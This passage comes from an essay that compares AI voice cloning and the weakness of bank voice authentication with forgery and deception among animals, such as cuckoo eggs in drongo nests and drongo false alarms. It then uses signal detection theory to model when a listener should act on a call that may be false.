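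Scientists and some courts objected to voiceprinting early on. In *People v. King*, a 1968 California case, seven defence witnesses opposed Kersta's claims. One of them, the phonetician Peter Ladefoged, likened Kersta's tests with voice mimics to parlour tricks. Kersta admitted that his process was an art and his opinion entirely subjective, and the appeal court rejected the method. Other courts kept admitting voiceprints as evidence. In 1979 the US National Research Council urged great caution, and by the late 1990s voiceprinting was dying out as a distinct forensic method. But in an INTERPOL survey published in 2016, police forces in several regions, including Africa and Asia, still named spectrograms as their most common approach.

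Yang and colleagues make a strong case against comparing voices to fingerprints, but whether voices are unique matters less for fraud than it seems. Even if no two people had ever sounded alike, a voice would identify its owner only as long as nobody else could produce it. Banknotes have unique serial numbers, for example, but a forger can copy them.

### How a clone breaks the link

Before telephones and sound recording, anyone who heard a woman's voice knew that she was nearby. The telephone carried her voice over long distances, but she still had to be at the other end. A recording could be played without her, but it could only repeat what she had already said. So if a familiar voice on the phone answered an unexpected question, the listener could be fairly sure that its owner was on the line, because a tape couldn't answer and a human impostor usually had the wrong voice.

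A voice clone sounds like the person it copies and can answer in conversation. Suppose a woman posts a video of herself talking. Her vocal tract gives the sound its resonances, and her habits give it rhythm and accent. A fraudster types a sentence, uses cloning software to give it the same characteristics, and plays the result to her parents over the phone. They correctly recognise the characteristics as hers and conclude that she is speaking, as they would have been right to do for most of the telephone's history. The sound still carries information about her body, although it can now be produced without her.

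In Riechert's spider experiment, the experimenter had to put a real weight on the web, so the vibrations still correctly showed that something heavy was there. With a voice clone, by contrast, the fraudster needs nothing that physically resembles the daughter's throat. Voice conversion does use a human throat, but the program replaces the characteristics of the speaker's throat with those of the daughter's.

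Human impressionists are more limited by their own bodies. The studies that Yang and colleagues review suggest that untrained people can shift their voices towards somebody else's, but perhaps not very far. Pitch is fairly easy to change, but anatomy, old speech habits and first language limit the rest. An impressionist with a long vocal tract can copy a short person's accent and favourite phrases, but can shorten the tract only a little. Impressionists also have to learn each new voice separately.

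*Vocal mimicry in Corvids* (Wascher, Waterhouse and Beheim, 2025) reports evidence of mimicry in 39 of 128 species in the crow family. The sounds they copied included human speech, lawnmowers and motorbikes, so a crow's body evidently doesn't confine it to crow-like sounds. Northern mockingbirds show some sign of a limit, because they prefer to copy species that sound like their own song, but they may simply find such sounds easier to learn. Even a gifted mimic has to hear a sound, practise it while listening to itself and make every copy with its own vocal organ. Cloning software can copy voices as different as a child's and a grandfather's without this practice.

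### A score and a threshold

Banks and call centres have automated the inference the parents made. AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* describes a typical system, which Amazon sold to call centres until May 2026. An agent first confirmed the customer's identity in another way, such as with a code sent by text message. The software then needed 30 seconds of the customer's speech to make a reference. On later calls, it compared 10 seconds of speech with the reference for the person the caller claimed to be and produced a score from 0 to 100. By default, a score of 90 or more authenticated the caller.

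If a call centre raises its acceptance threshold above 90, it will turn away more strangers, but also more genuine customers, such as those with sore throats. Researchers often quote the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent. Yang and colleagues cite a system that reduced this rate to 0.39 percent on a standard set of recordings, but warn that such figures don't carry over to other conditions. Shouting, whispering or a change of microphone can all make a genuine speaker harder to recognise, and some people have remained hard to recognise through several generations of software.

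A bigger problem with these error rates is the kind of impostor used in the test. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set limits for US government systems, say a biometric system must wrongly accept no more than one impostor in 10,000 and should wrongly reject fewer than 5 percent of genuine users. At those limits, a match has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,500. But these impostors are "zero-effort" ones, who present their own features without trying to imitate the genuine user. For people who present a fake, the guidelines recommend an acceptance rate below 7 percent. At 7 percent, a match has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.07, or about 14.

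That calculation applies to faces, fingerprints and irises. NIST sets no limit for voices because it forbids voice comparison, though its rules don't bind private banks. It restricts biometrics in general partly because the usual error rate doesn't account for active impersonation and because biometric features are not secrets.

According to the *Voice Identification Privacy Notice* (February 2025 version) from HMRC, the British tax authority, its software compares a caller with both the customer's stored voiceprint and a generic voice built from its customer database. This is a sensible way to tell the customer from a random stranger, because a resemblance is stronger evidence when few other people share it. However, neither comparison accounts for a machine imitating the customer. A good clone would resemble the customer much more than the generic voice, so the result would wrongly suggest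 that the caller was the customer.

### What liveness checks add

A liveness check is meant to fill this gap by looking for signs that the sound comes from a living person speaking at that moment, not from a loudspeaker or a program. Amazon's system ran this check as a separate test, with its own risk score for playback or synthetic speech. AWS notes that the test ran only if the call centre had switched on fraud detection. A centre that used speaker authentication alone got no warning, so a clone that scored 95 would have passed.

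Some checks work better against recordings than against clones. If a bank asks the caller to repeat a random sentence, a fraudster who has only a recording can't comply, but one with cloning software can type the sentence in. The bank then has to rely on software that detects synthetic speech, and the accuracy of that software varies with the cloning system and the phone line.

The bank doesn't control the caller's microphone, either. A fraudster can play a fake aloud into a phone, or bypass the microphone and insert the fake as data, which is called an injection attack. When a central system checks biometrics, NIST's rules require it to verify the sensor or device before taking a sample. A bank that answers an ordinary phone call has no comparable assurance that there is a microphone at the other end. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest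 NIST revision* reports that Kantara, which certifies identity services, has added injection attacks to its criteria.

### Who kept voice authentication

Banks have known about the weakness since at least 2023, when the journalist Joseph Cox broke into his own account at Lloyds Bank. According to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*, Cox uploaded five minutes of speech to a free cloning service, made some adjustments and gained access to his balance and recent transactions. His success proves that the attack could work, but not how often it would.

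Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* tells customers that a voice is unique and that "only you" can access account information with it. Callers enter their details and say "My voice is my password", the same phrase for everyone. Lloyds was still offering the service in November 2026. The bank promises never to ring customers and ask them to repeat the phrase, which would help against a fraudster who needs a recording of those words. But a fraudster can make a voice clone from a recording of different words and use it to produce the phrase. Lloyds also advises customers who use a speech synthesiser against Voice ID, because some machines share the same voice. The bank evidently understands that a synthetic voice needn't belong to one person, but treats this as a problem only for customers who depend on the machines.

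HMRC has expanded its system. Its *Voice Biometrics Project* (2025) scheduled the income tax line for July 2025, child benefit for October and National Insurance for November. Customers who enrol no longer have to answer security questions at the start of a call. HMRC's February 2025 privacy notice assured them that voiceprints "cannot be replicated or stolen". In the United States, Fidelity, which still offered voice authentication in July 2026, says much the same about its own voiceprints. These claims may be true of the encrypted file the institution stores, but a fraudster with a clone doesn't need that file, because the customer's voice is available elsewhere.

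Schwab and Vanguard were also still advertising the method in 2026, and so was Australian Government Architecture's *Australian Taxation Office voice authentication solution*. These pages show that the service exists, but not what else an institution checks in the background, such as the caller's number or the size of a transfer.

Other banks still use the voice but no longer rely on it alone. *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, published by American Banker in 2025, describes banks combining it with a PIN or a security question and adding liveness checks. In American Banker's survey of 125 executives from banks, credit unions and payment firms, a third had encountered deepfake attacks and changed their processes, while 20 percent had no formal plan. The survey covered all kinds of deepfakes, so it doesn't show how many changed their voice checks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief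 executive, told a Federal Reserve conference that July that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprint authentication. That is a fair description of systems that accept the voice alone. If the caller must also give a PIN, a fraudster still has to steal it, but the account's protection then comes mostly from the PIN.

The clearest withdrawal was by a supplier, Amazon, which closed Voice ID to new customers in May 2025 and ended it a year later. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025) quotes a consultant who blames Amazon's handling of the product. Because Amazon pointed its customers to another voice-security company, its exit is poor evidence that call centres were giving up on voice identification.

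### Does seeing the speaker help?

A common suggestion is to switch to video, so that the receiver can watch the person speak. This gives the fraudster more to fake, but a camera, like a microphone, only sends data, which can be faked. In Hong Kong, an employee transferred about HK$200 million after a video conference in which fraudsters had faked the chief financial officer's voice and picture. *The voice fraud threat to banking* (Goldstein and Sattar, 2026) describes what seems to be the same case, with a loss of $25 million, as a call with a cloned voice, and omits the faked video, which is the most relevant detail here. Benda (2026) warned the US Senate's committee on ageing in testimony that seeing or hearing somebody can no longer count as proof of identity.

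Video makes faking harder as long as the software for faking faces is worse than the software for faking voices. A receiver can ask the caller to turn sideways or pass a hand across the face, and a poor fake may visibly distort. But this tests the fraudster's software, which can be improved in a way that a spider's weight can't, so a better program may pass the same test next year.

Meeting in person is different because the sound and light reach the receiver without passing through a device that the fraudster controls. When a daughter speaks in her parents' kitchen, they hear the voice come directly from her body. A mimic would have to look like her, which almost nobody does, would risk arrest on the spot, and could not try the same fraud on a thousand families in an afternoon.

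Physical presence therefore restores the index almost completely for the parents. It does less for a bank clerk who has never met the customer. The clerk can be sure that a living person is at the counter, but needs an identity card or a stored photograph to know who it is. Seeing and hearing the person adds little if the card is forged, or if a fraudster originally opened the account in the customer's name.

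## Individual signatures and their forgers

A bird on her nest is in much the same position as the parents in their kitchen. She can see the eggs directly, with no phone or camera in between, and has to decide whether they are all hers or one may be a cuckoo's. In many species that cuckoos exploit, each female lays eggs with her own colour and pattern throughout her life, so she can spot an egg that doesn't fit. Biologists call these patterns egg signatures. Like voices, they identify individuals, and field experiments have tested how reliably birds can use them to detect very good forgeries.

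### Why it pays to look different

Being recognisable can be an advantage even where there are no cuckoos. Females of the paper wasp *Polistes fuscatus* have varied yellow, brown and black markings on the face and abdomen, which they use to recognise one another. Sheehan and Tibbetts (2009), in *Evolution of Identity Signals*, found that wasps with distinctive looks received less aggression than wasps with ordinary ones. A look loses this advantage as it spreads, because other wasps begin to confuse those that share it, so the population stays varied.

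A wasp could stand out by having an extreme form of one trait, such as the yellowest face in the colony, but a face can only be so yellow. Combining several traits that vary independently gives far more room. If there are k such traits, each with m equally common forms, the number of different looks is

N = mᵏ

and a randomly chosen stranger shares any given look with probability 1/N. Sheehan, Choo and Tibbetts (2017), in *Heritable variation in colour patterns mediating individual recognition*, scored five markings on each wasp from 0 to 4. Five independent traits with five equally common forms would give 5⁵, or 3,125 looks. If the markings all grew and shrank together, there would be only five.

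Real wasps fall in between. Among 856 females from 83 nests, the yellow stripe above the antennae had almost no genetic correlation with the black on the lower face (−0.02), but the black on the face had a strong negative genetic correlation with the brown on the abdomen (−0.68). Sheehan and colleagues conclude that being recognisable maintains variety in several separate sets of genes. They also cite research finding that measurements of the human face correlate less with one another than measurements of the rest of the body do.

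Egg traits such as the size of the spots vary continuously, so nobody can simply count the looks. Caves, Stevens and colleagues (2015), in *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures*, used entropy instead, which is higher the harder it is to predict what a random female's egg looks like. For traits that follow bell curves, it comes to

H = constant + Σ ln σᵢ + ½ ln det R

where σᵢ is the spread of trait i and R is the table of correlations between the traits. For two traits with correlation r, det R is 1 − r². If they are uncorrelated, the last term is zero. If r is 0.9, it is −0.83, which shrinks the range of egg types to 44 percent of what it would otherwise be. Females can therefore become more distinctive without any trait becoming more extreme.

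Caves and colleagues compared 22 species of African warblers and weavers, 12 of them hosts of cuckoos or cuckoo finches in the study area. The hosts' eggs had higher entropy, mainly because their traits were less correlated. Single traits also varied more among hosts, but this result depended on which species counted as hosts. This comparison can't show that the parasites caused the difference. Better evidence comes from two populations of village weavers whose eggs became less varied in appearance within 200 years of escaping brood parasites.

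### Honest at no extra cost

These signatures need no handicap to keep them honest. *Signaling Individual Identity versus Quality* (Dale, Lank and Reeve, 2001) predicted that identity signals should be easy to produce and unrelated to their bearer's condition. Signals of quality need a handicap because every peacock would gain by looking like the best one, so something has to stop the weak ones from doing it. But no egg pattern is better than the others, so a bird with speckled eggs would gain nothing by laying blotched ones, and there is no exaggeration for a handicap to prevent. The prediction fits at least the white-throated sparrow. In *Multiple signaling functions of song in a polymorphic species*, the pitch of the males' songs, which seems to identify the singer, had no detectable relation to fitness.

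The cuckoo gains from faking and probably uses no more pigment than the host does, so c is low in the cheating condition. A host that throws out the egg imposes no penalty beyond the loss of that egg. Variety among host eggs protects the host by keeping p, the chance of belief, low, because even a well-made cuckoo egg will usually have the wrong pattern for the nest.

A good signature should differ between females, but a female's own eggs should look alike, or she will throw some of them out. These two demands conflict. Dixit, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Repeatable randomness, invariant properties, and the design of biological signatures of identity*, measured both in 125 clutches of the tawny-flanked prinia, a small African warbler. The more unusual a female's pattern was, the less consistent her eggs tended to be (r = −0.39). They suggest that randomness in how the shell acquires its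 markings creates differences both between females and among a single female's eggs. Caves, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*, found a similar conflict across species. Species whose individual egg traits varied more between females had less uniform clutches, whether or not they were hosts.

### The drongo and the cuckoo

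The hardest test of egg signatures so far involves the fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, and the African cuckoo, which specialises in laying its eggs in drongo nests. Both species' eggs range from white to reddish-brown and may be plain, speckled or blotched. In *When perfection isn't enough*, Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) found cuckoo eggs in 17.3 percent of 196 drongo nests in southern Zambia, though they sometimes didn't recognise a cuckoo egg until it hatched.

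Lund and colleagues first compared the two species' eggs. They measured the background colour with a spectrophotometer and converted the readings into what a drongo would see. The average cuckoo and drongo eggs differed by 0.12 units in colour and 0.56 in brightness, on a scale where a bird should not be able to see any difference below 1. Among 166 drongo eggs and 26 cuckoo eggs with patterns, they found no significant difference in the contrast, size or number of markings. The markings did differ in how much of the egg they covered, probably because blotched eggs were more common among the cuckoos. The eggs themselves did not differ in size or shape.

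A statistical program that classified eggs by colour and pattern was right for 65.0 percent of the cuckoo eggs and 67.1 percent of the drongo eggs, compared with 50 percent by chance. A drongo egg was therefore only about 1.9 times as likely as a cuckoo egg to be labelled a drongo's (67.1 ÷ 35.0). A drongo that relied on a general idea of what drongo eggs look like could barely tell them from cuckoo eggs.

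Drongos do much better than that. In 114 nests, the team replaced one egg with one from another drongo female, as a stand-in for a cuckoo's. Over the next four days, the birds rejected 76 of the foreign eggs and accepted 38. In six nests, they removed one of their own eggs, either instead of the foreign egg or along with it.

The rejection rate of two in three is not the rate that cuckoos face, because Lund and colleagues deliberately chose similar eggs where they could. With random eggs, the drongos would have accepted only about 10 of the 114, too few to show how closely an egg must match to be accepted. The researchers then fitted an equation that predicts the chance of rejection from the overall distance between two patterns, combining five measurements. This worked slightly better than treating the traits separately. A large mismatch in any trait can lead the birds to reject an egg,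 and which trait that is depends on the pair of eggs.

Finally, Lund and colleagues ran a simulation that drew a real drongo egg and a real cuckoo egg at random, measured the distance between them and used the equation to predict the drongo's response. Over 1,000 draws, the predicted rejection rate was 93.7 percent. They then calculated the rate as if every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo the average cuckoo egg, and it fell to 35.9 percent. The drongos' judgement was the same in both calculations, so variety in the eggs alone cut the cuckoo's chance of success from 64.1 percent to 6.3 percent, about tenfold.

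These predictions rest on only 28 cuckoo eggs and an equation that explains about 30 percent of the variation in the drongos' decisions, so 93.7 percent is a rough estimate. The difference between the two rates is more reliable because both come from the same eggs and equation. But drongos with uniform eggs might not judge eggs as real drongos do, because they would have evolved under different conditions.

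African cuckoos still lay in drongo nests despite this rate of rejection. A female that lays 20 eggs a year would get 1.26 of them accepted. Only about a fifth of drongo nests survive, so she would produce one surviving chick every four years. Lund and colleagues suggest that African cuckoos may live long enough to make up for it, or that cuckoos from places with less discerning drongos keep this population going. A low success rate can be enough for a cheat when each attempt takes few resources. The fraudster in the earlier example, who hopes for $5,000, would make $315 per call on average with a 6.3 percent chance of being believed. Each call costs $105, so calling families as discerning as drongos would still be profitable.

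### Prinias, cisticolas and cuckoo finches

The cuckoo finch is a less accurate forger. It lays in the nests of several small warblers, including the tawny-flanked prinia, and the same kind of program that barely separated cuckoo eggs from drongo eggs identified 87.2 percent of cuckoo finch eggs correctly. Prinias nevertheless often fail to reject eggs from other prinias. In Spottiswoode and Stevens's *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* (2011), they rejected 63 of 125. Colour and several pattern features together predicted which eggs they rejected, but explained only about 27 percent of the variation.

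If copying helps the finches, their eggs should become better copies over time. *An evolutionary chase*, the researchers' own account, describes how they tested this using a collection of eggs from the same part of Zambia that went back to 1970. They measured the complexity of the patterns because prinia eggs are more complex than cuckoo finch eggs, and a difference in complexity makes a prinia more likely to notice a foreign egg. Both species should therefore have evolved more complex patterns, the finches to match prinia eggs and the prinias to make their own eggs harder to match.

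The egg patterns of both the host and its forger changed in complexity at about the same rate between 1970 and 2020. Using complexity alone, a program assigned 72 percent of the older eggs and 70 percent of the newer ones to the right species, so the forgers made no detectable gain. The comparison could have missed a small gain, and it covers only one feature of the pattern. Something else might also have changed both species' eggs, but the obvious alternatives seem unlikely. The main predators there are snakes, which hunt mostly by smell and body heat, and a warming climate should favour fewer markings because dark pigment absorbs heat.

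The zitting cisticola, another of the finch's hosts, does better than the prinia with what looks like a simpler signature. Its eggs are blue or white, with speckles or blotches that are either pale or dark. Three traits with two forms each could make eight types, but no female lays eggs with dark blotches, which leaves six. If the six were equally common, a random egg would match a given clutch one time in six.

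In *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026) swapped eggs in 90 cisticola nests. The birds rejected 51 of the 52 foreign eggs that differed in type from their own and accepted 35 of the 38 that matched. A cisticola rejected one of her own eggs only once. Dixit and colleagues estimated from measurements of real cuckoo finch eggs that cisticolas would accept 15.2 percent of them and prinias 34.7 percent.

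A cisticola needs only to check whether an egg is of her type. Prinia eggs vary continuously, so a prinia needs an acceptance threshold and, like a call centre, must trade false acceptances against false rejections. The study covers only four host species, so other differences between them may contribute, but its simulations show that distinct types can reduce false acceptances without adding false rejections. A voice also varies continuously, whereas a password, like a cisticola's egg, either matches or doesn't.

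### Copying a population and copying an individual

The defence that works for drongos depends on three conditions:

1. The receiver knows the genuine signature and compares each candidate with it.
2. Signatures vary so much that any one forgery fits only a small share of the population.
3. The forger has to settle on a forgery without knowing which signature it must match, and can't pick out a target that the forgery happens to fit.

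If all three hold, most forgeries fail even if the forgers as a group match the population perfectly, because each forger still has to match a particular individual.

An African cuckoo that lays in a drongo's nest is unlikely to fool the drongo, who knows her own eggs. A simulation shows that a random cuckoo egg rarely matches them. The cuckoo may well see the clutch, since she removes one of the drongo's eggs when she lays, but by then her own egg is already coloured. A bird's shell gland colours the egg a few hours before laying, and the cuckoo has no known way of adjusting the pattern to what she sees. She could still choose nests that suit her eggs. Nobody seems to have ruled this out for the African cuckoo, but Caves and colleagues report in two papers that cuckoo finches and diederik cuckoos, which parasitise weavers, lay haphazardly among the nests of their host species.

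Someone who clones a voice from a recording of the victim's daughter violates the last condition, because the fraudster already had her signature before making the forgery. Her parents know her voice, and it may well differ from every other voice in the country. But the software only needs to produce a voice that resembles the clip, rather than voices that are typical of young women.

Suppose there are n equally common signatures and the genuine sender always matches. A forger who has to guess will match with probability 1/n, so a match has a likelihood ratio of n, and more variety makes it stronger evidence. If the forger instead copies the individual and passes 80 percent of the time, the ratio is barely above 1, as in the petrol call, and it is the same whether the world has six distinguishable voices or eight billion.

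Zero-effort impostors in biometric tests are in roughly the same position as the cuckoo, and so are some phone fraudsters. A caller who rings a thousand numbers and sobs "Mum, it's me" in the same young woman's voice will reach many mothers whose daughters sound nothing like that. If those mothers are calm enough to notice the mismatch, the variation among voices protects them as variation among eggs protects drongos. To do better, the fraudster has to find a recording of a particular person and connect it to the phone number of someone who loves her. This research has to be done for each target, and it may now take more work than the cloning.

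### A cuckoo that could see the clutch

We can test this reasoning by imagining a cuckoo that can look into a nest in the morning and lay a matching egg in the afternoon. Everything else stays the same, including how much drongo eggs vary and how well drongos spot foreign ones.

Lund and colleagues' equation gives an idea of how well a cuckoo that could copy any drongo's egg would do. The two average eggs in their hypothetical population differed by 0.75 units of pattern distance, where the chance of rejection was 35.9 percent. If the cuckoo's copying errors stayed below 0.75, her chance of rejection would be no higher than that in any nest. The drongos would accept 13 or more of her 20 eggs a year, and she would raise at least two or three chicks a year instead of one every four years. The drongos' variety would no longer help them, because if a female evolved a new pattern, this cuckoo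 would copy it as easily as any other.

The drongos would still have some defences. A female that laid nearly identical eggs could notice smaller errors in a copy, so consistency would become more valuable than variety. She could also attack any cuckoo that came to look. But she couldn't demand a closer match than her own eggs have to one another without rejecting some of them. There is little room for such strictness with voices, because on clean recordings the clones described earlier scored closer to the speaker than other genuine recordings of that speaker did.

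The imaginary cuckoo may have an advantage over a voice cloner because she sees the same eggs as the drongo. A fraudster with a cheerful holiday video has never heard how the daughter sounds when she is frightened, but her parents have. The software fills the gap with what it learned from other speakers, and the result may be wrong in ways that only people close to her could detect. Experiments are needed to measure how often they do. The comparison with the cuckoo shows only that they can't count on the uniqueness of her voice.

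Some real parasites come a little closer to this imaginary cuckoo. Bronze-cuckoo chicks, for example, adjust their begging calls to the hosts feeding them.

### What would restore the defence

Parents could rely on a signature again if forgers never had the chance to inspect it, but a voice is hard to keep secret. A daughter who tried would have to stay out of videos, delete her voicemail greeting and say nothing to unknown callers, and she still couldn't remove the recordings other people had already posted. Teachers and salespeople could hardly do their jobs that way. She would also have to let her parents hear her voice, because they can't recognise one they haven't heard.

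Some features of speech stay within a family, such as a childhood nickname or the way a daughter begins her calls home. A clone made from her public videos wouldn't include them, though a fraudster could learn them from a private message or an intercepted call. Her parents also have to notice when they are missing, and receivers don't always use a trait that is informative. Dixit, Chen and colleagues found that the fine scale of the markings on prinia eggs is more alike within a clutch than between clutches, which should make it a good sign of whose egg it is. Yet in 119 field experiments, differences in scale did not predict which eggs the prinias rejected. A family that wants to rely on a nickname would do better to agree on it beforehand and ask for it.

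The other possibility is a signature that changes faster than anyone can copy it. Prinias have kept ahead of cuckoo finches this way for fifty years, but the finches also need generations to change their eggs. A fraudster can copy a voice from half a minute of audio, so the daughter's voice would have to change from one call to the next, and then her parents wouldn't recognise it either. This is again the conflict between consistency and distinctiveness, and here no voice could meet both demands.

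Dixit and colleagues contrast egg patterns with digital signatures, which computers can easily make both complex and exactly reproducible. An authenticator app, for example, combines a stored secret with the time to produce a new six-digit number every 30 seconds. Anyone with the same secret can calculate the current number. To a fraudster without the secret, the numbers look random. A guess succeeds about once in a million attempts, and old numbers no longer work.

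Checking a code from an app would take a family more effort than recognising a voice. Parents and daughter would have to set up the app in advance and keep it working when they change phones, and the parents would have to insist on the code while someone who sounds exactly like her is crying on the line. The code also depends on the device. If a thief took the daughter's phone, she would fail the check when she rang from a stranger's, and the thief would pass it if he could unlock hers.

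## When a listener should act on a call that may be false

A parent who insists on a code may turn away a daughter who really is in danger, but one who doesn't may be defrauded, as Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, was. Arshad (2026) reports in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* that a man rang her from an unknown number one morning in May 2026 and said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He played what sounded like the daughter in a panic, saying that she was sorry and scared. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico.

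She was wrong about the call, but paying wasn't necessarily foolish. If there was even a small chance that the cartel had her daughter, $5,400 may have seemed a low price. Many animals face the same choice when they hear an alarm and can't tell whether the caller has seen a hawk or wants their food.

### Two kinds of mistake

Engineers developed signal detection theory to separate messages from random noise. It applies when genuine and false signals overlap, so any rule for telling them apart will sometimes fail. In 1989, the biologist H. Kern Reeve used it to model animals that must accept some individuals and reject others, such as a bee guarding the entrance to her nest. Like a call centre, the guard needs an acceptance threshold, and a stricter one keeps out more robbers but also more of her own sisters.

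The same happens with voices. Suppose a mother scores how closely each caller's voice resembles her daughter's. Her daughter's own scores vary because she sometimes has a cold or a bad line, and they follow a bell curve. Scores for poor imitations follow a curve of the same width but average two standard deviations lower, while scores for good clones average only a fifth of a standard deviation lower. These numbers are invented, and real listeners may do better or worse.

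| Lowest score the mother accepts | Genuine calls rejected | Poor imitations accepted | Good clones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations below her daughter's average | 2% | 50% | 96% |
| One standard deviation below | 16% | 16% | 79% |
| Her daughter's average | 50% | 2% | 42% |

When imitations are poor, the mother can set how closely a voice must match her daughter's, depending on whether she would rather reject a real call or accept a fake one. If the clones are good, she would accept 42 percent of the fakes even with a threshold strict enough to reject half of her daughter's calls. The match is then very weak evidence of who is calling, so she has to decide on other grounds.

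In Reeve's models, the best threshold depends on how often the receiver meets each kind of visitor and how harmful each mistake is. *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020) gives several examples. Honeybees accept both nest-mates and strangers more readily when nectar is plentiful, because robbers then do less damage. Predators are more wary of imprecise mimics of venomous coral snakes where they are likely to meet a real one.

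Scharf and colleagues searched 361 papers that cite Reeve's work and found 45 that had tested a prediction from it. About 80 percent of these agreed with the prediction, 9 percent disagreed and the rest partly agreed. Reeve co-wrote the review. Most of the tests used the model of a guard at a nest, so the support is weaker for other situations. In one exception, paper wasps made more mistakes of both kinds when their colony contained a parasitic wasp. A change of threshold can't explain this, since it would reduce one kind of mistake while increasing the other. Scharf and colleagues suggest that the parasites may be manipulating the workers' ability to discriminate.

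### How likely a call has to be

Let r be the chance that a call is real, B the benefit of answering a real call instead of ignoring it, and L the loss from answering a false one. If ignoring the call counts as zero, responding brings on average

rB − (1 − r)L

This is greater than zero when

r > L ÷ (B + L)

If B is $500,000 and L is $5,000 for a parent, the right-hand side is 5,000 ÷ 505,000, or just under 1 percent. The parent gains on average by paying even if 99 calls in 100 are fake, so responding can be rational even when most calls are fake.

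B is the value of the difference that paying would make to the daughter's chance of survival, not the value of her life. If her parents value her life at $10 million and think that paying would raise her chance of survival by five percentage points, B is $500,000. If they think that paying would make no difference, B is zero, and no probability that the call is genuine is high enough to justify paying.

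The chance r must reflect everything the parent knows, including how strong a familiar voice is as evidence. Suppose there are 1,000 fake kidnapping calls for every real one. In the earlier example, when only a human impressionist could imitate the daughter, a convincing voice multiplied the odds by 98. That brings r to about 9 percent, so the parent should pay. When the voice could be a clone, it multiplies the odds by only 1.2, so r is about 0.1 percent and the parent should not pay. A parent who still trusts voices as much as before will pay by mistake, even if they weigh the stakes correctly.

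The rule also treats every call as a separate decision. Turner, Spike and Magrath (2023), in *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, modelled animals that flee when they hear another species' alarm. A low threshold for fleeing works better when missing a predator does more harm than fleeing for nothing. But if predators are extremely common, animals in the model do better by ignoring more alarms, because constant fleeing uses up their energy and leaves no time to feed. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, also found that more predators can make prey less responsive when the danger extends to future decisions.

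Parents have limited reserves too. If 1 percent of these calls were real, a parent who always paid would give fraudsters $495,000 for every real kidnapping, and most families would run out of money long before that. The money might also pay for more calls to other families. The simple rule works better for a household that gets one such call in a lifetime than for one that gets them every week.

### Drongos that cry hawk

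The fork-tailed drongo, which guards its own nest so well against cuckoos, uses mimicry to get food. In the Kalahari Desert, it follows meerkats and groups of birds called pied babblers. When the drongo sees a predator, it gives an alarm and they run for cover. But when one of them finds a large piece of food, the drongo may give a false alarm and take the food they leave behind.

National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk* reports on biologist Tom Flower's first study of these thefts, in which he tracked 50 drongos over eleven months. The drongos gave about three false alarms for every true one. Meerkats and babblers that heard Flower's recordings were as likely to abandon their food for a false alarm as for a true one. This makes sense under the response rule, because if one alarm in four is real, fleeing is the better choice whenever escaping a real predator is worth more than three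 times the food.

In a later study, *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, Flower (2014) and two colleagues watched 64 drongos for 847.5 hours and saw 688 attempts at theft. They cite an earlier estimate that stolen food makes up 23 percent of the drongos' diet by weight. False alarms account for only part of that, since drongos in the first study used them in only about half of their thefts. The birds used 51 types of alarm call to deceive, 45 of them imitations of other species. Each drongo had 9 to 32 types. Drongos that could imitate their victim's alarm did so more often when robbing that species than when robbing others.

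The team then tested how the imitations affect wild babblers that had been given food. Twenty babblers took longer to start feeding again after an imitation of a starling's or a babbler's alarm than after a drongo's own alarm. In a second experiment, 22 babblers heard three alarms at intervals of 20 minutes. Their response got shorter if all three alarms were the same, but not if the third was of a different type.

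Wild drongos appear to take advantage of this. In 151 repeated attempts on the same target, they changed their call 74 percent of the time, and were more likely to do so if the last attempt had failed. After a failure, drongos that changed their call succeeded more often than those that repeated it. These last two results were barely statistically significant and come from observation, so drongos that switched may have differed in other ways from those that didn't. The playback experiments are stronger evidence, but they show only how the babblers react.

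A babbler that stops trusting one call can still be fooled by another. Flower suggests that a species able to recognise individual drongos could do better by judging each caller's reputation across all its calls. He also notes that drongos may eventually run out of calls that work.

Babblers in large groups have another defence. Ridley and Raihani (2007), in *Facultative response to a kleptoparasite by the cooperatively breeding pied babbler*, found that small groups post fewer lookouts when a drongo is present and respond strongly to its alarms. Large groups post more lookouts, chase the drongo away and rarely respond to its alarms, and it steals less from them. Group size wasn't varied experimentally, but the pattern fits the response rule. A babbler whose own lookout would probably warn it of a hawk gains less by answering the drongo, so B is smaller. A small group tolerates some theft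 because it needs the drongo's true alarms. Families get no such benefit from a fraudster, who never warns them of a real kidnapping.

### A false flock

*This animal uses a brutal catfishing method to entice sex*, by Yarlagadda, describes research on superb lyrebirds published in 2021 by Anastasia Dalziell and colleagues. Small birds of several species sometimes gather to harass a predator, which biologists call mobbing. A male lyrebird can imitate the alarm calls of a whole mobbing flock at once, along with the sound of small wings beating. He does this only when a female tries to leave his display area without mating, and during mating itself. The researchers found no predators nearby at these times.

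When Dalziell's team played the imitation through loudspeakers, other birds approached as if to join a real flock, which shows that the imitation is convincing. The team had not yet tested whether it makes females stay. The timing suggests that it does, and a female who thinks a predator is hiding nearby has good reason not to move, but she might respond to the song for some other reason.

In an earlier experiment that Scharf and colleagues review, grey shrike-thrushes became more suspicious of a lyrebird's imitation of their song when they also heard the lyrebird's ordinary song. This sign of a nearby mimic raised their threshold for accepting a song as genuine. Reeve's model predicts a trade-off in which the birds would also change how often they rejected genuine song, but they did not.

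### Looking before running

So far the receiver has had only two options, but an animal can often look around before it runs, and a parent can ring the daughter's own number. Let k be the cost of checking, including any harm from the delay, and assume for now that the check always gives the right answer. Checking first brings on average rB − k, because the receiver then responds only to real calls. This is better than responding at once if k is less than (1 − r)L, and better than ignoring the call if k is less than rB. Checking is therefore the best choice when

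k ÷ B < r < 1 − k ÷ L

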